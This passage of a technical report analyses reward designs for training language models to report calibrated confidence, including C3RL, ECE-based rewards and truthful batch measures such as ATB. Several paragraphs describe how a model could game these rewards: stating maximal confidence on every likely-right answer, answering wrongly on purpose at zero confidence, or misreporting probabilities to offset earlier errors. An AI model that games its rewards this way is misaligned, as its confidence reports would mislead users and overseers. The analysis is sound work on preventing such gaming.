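The version trained on its own labels should end up reporting only confidences of 0 and 1. The AUC of such a model is the average of the share of right answers it marks 1 and the share of wrong answers it marks 0. If it mismarked 17% of each, it would have an ECE of 0.17 and an AUC of 0.83. On the 2024 AIME problems, this version had an ECE of 0.170 and an AUC of 0.831. These figures match what the derivation predicts, though other distributions of confidence could also produce them.

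Using group accuracy alone as the target gave a low ECE on MATH-500 (0.038) but a high one on the 2025 AIME problems (0.433). The target's optimum doesn't explain the AIME result, because a model that reported its true success rate on each question would be calibrated on average. The model may have estimated its success rate poorly on problems this hard, and this target did little to reward it for finding flaws in the solution it had just written.

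### C3RL's reference accuracy

*Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also measures accuracy over several attempts, but only once, before training. The untrained model answers each question ten times. During training, the paper's method, C3RL, adds 0.5 points for a right answer to a question that the untrained model always got wrong, and subtracts 0.5 for a wrong answer to one it always got right. This reward is zero for the roughly 64% of training questions that fall in neither class.

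Despite its name, the reference-accuracy reward does not compare accuracy with the stated confidence. The model earns the same reward whatever confidence it reports, so the reward is proper but not strictly proper, like the right-or-wrong reward. In effect, it gives correctness more weight on some questions than on others.

A separate calibration reward depends on the model's stated confidence, a whole number from 1 to 10. A right answer earns 0.1 points if the confidence is above 5 and loses 0.1 otherwise, and the signs are reversed for a wrong answer. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, every number from 6 to 10 earns 0.04 points on average. This is the one-half reward from the start of the report, so honest reports earn the highest average reward, but writing 10 for every answer that is more likely right than wrong earns just as much. Answering wrong on purpose would lower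 the model's reward, because even at low confidence a right answer earns 0.7 points more in total than a wrong one.

Yang and colleagues compared the rewards on three text question sets, including the exam collections AGIEval and MMLU.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Right-or-wrong | 65.3% | 0.55 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RLCR | 64.4% | 0.67 | 0.163 |
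| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | C3RL without reference reward | 64.7% | 0.68 | 0.142 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | C3RL | 64.5% | 0.70 | 0.107 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Right-or-wrong | 48.9% | 0.55 | 0.380 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RLCR | 46.7% | 0.71 | 0.112 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | C3RL without reference reward | 49.3% | 0.68 | 0.147 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | C3RL | 50.1% | 0.69 | 0.159 |

The reference reward did not consistently improve calibration, although Yang and colleagues credit it with doing so. It lowered ECE for Qwen but raised it slightly for Llama, and adding it to RLCR raised ECE from 0.203 to 0.214 on AGIEval and from 0.174 to 0.190 on MMLU. The reward does not depend on confidence, so there is no reason to expect it to move ECE in a consistent direction.

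They also found that RLCR's confidences clustered at 1 and 10 while C3RL's were more evenly spread, and they attribute this to C3RL's threshold. But the threshold gives the model no reason to prefer 7 to 10. C3RL more likely left intermediate numbers in place because its reward doesn't favor one number over another on the same side of the threshold.

### Calibration error as the reward

A more direct idea is to reward the policy for a low ECE over the whole batch. Suppose the policy has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half. If it reports 0.5 for every question, it looks calibrated, since about half its answers are right. In an infinitely large batch, the honest reports and the flat 0.5 both have an ECE of zero, so they earn the same reward.

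In a finite batch, chance makes the accuracy in each bin differ a little from the true probability. Honest reports fill two bins, and ECE adds up the size of both errors. The flat report puts everything in one bin, where an excess of right answers among the easy questions can cancel a shortage among the hard ones. If the batch contains exactly half of each kind, the ECE of honest reports is about 1.4 times as high as the flat report's. If the questions come at random, the mix also varies, which adds to the flat report's error, and honest reports have a slightly lower ECE.

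The table gives approximate expected values for a batch of 512 independent answers. ATB is an alternative measure explained below.

| Reports | ECE, exact half | ECE, random mix | ATB, exact half | ATB, random mix | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.00018 | 0.00018 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 on all | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.00018 | 0.00049 | 0.25 |
| 1 on all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

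ECE strongly penalizes writing 1 everywhere but gives the first two rows almost the same score, although a reader can use only the first to judge which answers to trust. When reports make finer distinctions, ECE can even score honest reports worse than a constant one. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread between 1/3 and 2/3. If every distinct number has its own bin, each honest report is alone in its bin and differs from its outcome by at least 1/3. If every report is 0.5 instead, the error shrinks towards zero as the batch grows.

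It is also hard to assign credit to individual rollouts. If every rollout received the batch's ECE as its reward, subtracting the group mean would cancel it. If each rollout were instead rewarded only on the gap between confidence and accuracy in its own bin, a single answer would barely affect the gap in a large bin. An answer with a 90% chance of being right could then receive as much reward with a stated confidence of 0.1 as with 0.9, provided that the other answers given at 0.1 were right about 10% of the time. A model could also get a perfect ECE by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence of 0, so the reward would need a bonus for correct answers.

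### Truthful measures for forecasts made in sequence

A calibration measure is truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimizes the expected error. This is propriety applied to a whole set of forecasts. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) began the systematic study of this property for a forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast.

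In one example, events come in blocks of three: a fair coin flip, an event that never happens, and one that always does. An honest forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1. After 100 blocks, the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about four, which counts as calibration error. A strategic forecaster can reduce this error to zero by also reporting 0.5 for the impossible event after heads and for the certain event after tails, so that exactly half of the events given 0.5 happen.

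The Brier score is truthful here, but it isn't a calibration measure in the usual sense, because honest forecasts of coin flips score 0.25 no matter how many flips there are. Haghtalab and colleagues wanted an error that becomes negligible for correct forecasts and stays large for wrong ones. They pick a random subset of the events and compute a smoothed calibration error on it. The forecaster no longer knows which past errors will count, so it can't reliably cancel them.

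This guarantees only that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable one. Truthfulness is therefore approximate, and some misreports may still score better. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts can be exactly truthful in this setting. After a rare run of bad luck, a forecaster can always gain by misreporting later probabilities to offset its earlier errors. They also show that subtracting an allowance for sampling noise from the calibration error, then adding a small amount of Brier score, makes the possible gain very small.

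### Truthful measures for a batch

A policy doesn't see the outcomes of earlier rollouts while writing a batch, so it cannot use the trick with the coin flips. Hartline and colleagues show that exact truthfulness is possible in this setting if the outcomes are independent. Their averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) works as follows:

1. Draw a cut-off at random between 0 and 1, and split the reports into those below it and the rest.
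2. In each part, add up the differences between report and outcome, and square the sum.
3. Add the two squares and divide by *T*², where *T* is the number of reports.
4. Average the result over all cut-offs.

Unlike the usual squared version of ECE, this does not divide by the size of each bin. That removes the advantage of pooling, because the variances of independent outcomes add up to the same total however the reports divide them. The expected error is

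ATB against the true probabilities + (1/*T*²) Σ *pₜ*(1 − *pₜ*).

The second term is the same for all reports, and the first is zero for honest ones, so no misreport can do better.

Hartline and colleagues prove that truthfulness is strict, meaning honest reports are the unique optimum, when the questions are drawn independently at random. This does not hold for a fixed set of questions. If exactly half are of each kind, reporting 0.5 for every question ties with honesty, as the table shows. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends truthful batch measures to more than two outcomes and finds them less sensitive to the choice of bins.

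As a training reward, ATB would still give very little reward for telling easy questions from hard ones, because it almost entirely penalizes being wrong on average. For calibrated reports, its expected value is the Brier score divided by *T*. In a batch of 512, replacing the flat 0.5 with honest reports improves ATB by 0.0003 and the average squared gap by 0.16.

Rollouts also break the independence assumption. Suppose two rollouts give the same answer to a question, and that answer has a 50% chance of being right. Two honest reports of 0.5 have an expected ATB of 0.25. A policy that writes 0.4 or 0.6 at random each time lowers it to 0.243, because the cut-off sometimes separates the two reports, and their errors are then squared separately instead of being added first. Using one rollout per question would avoid this, but GRPO needs several.
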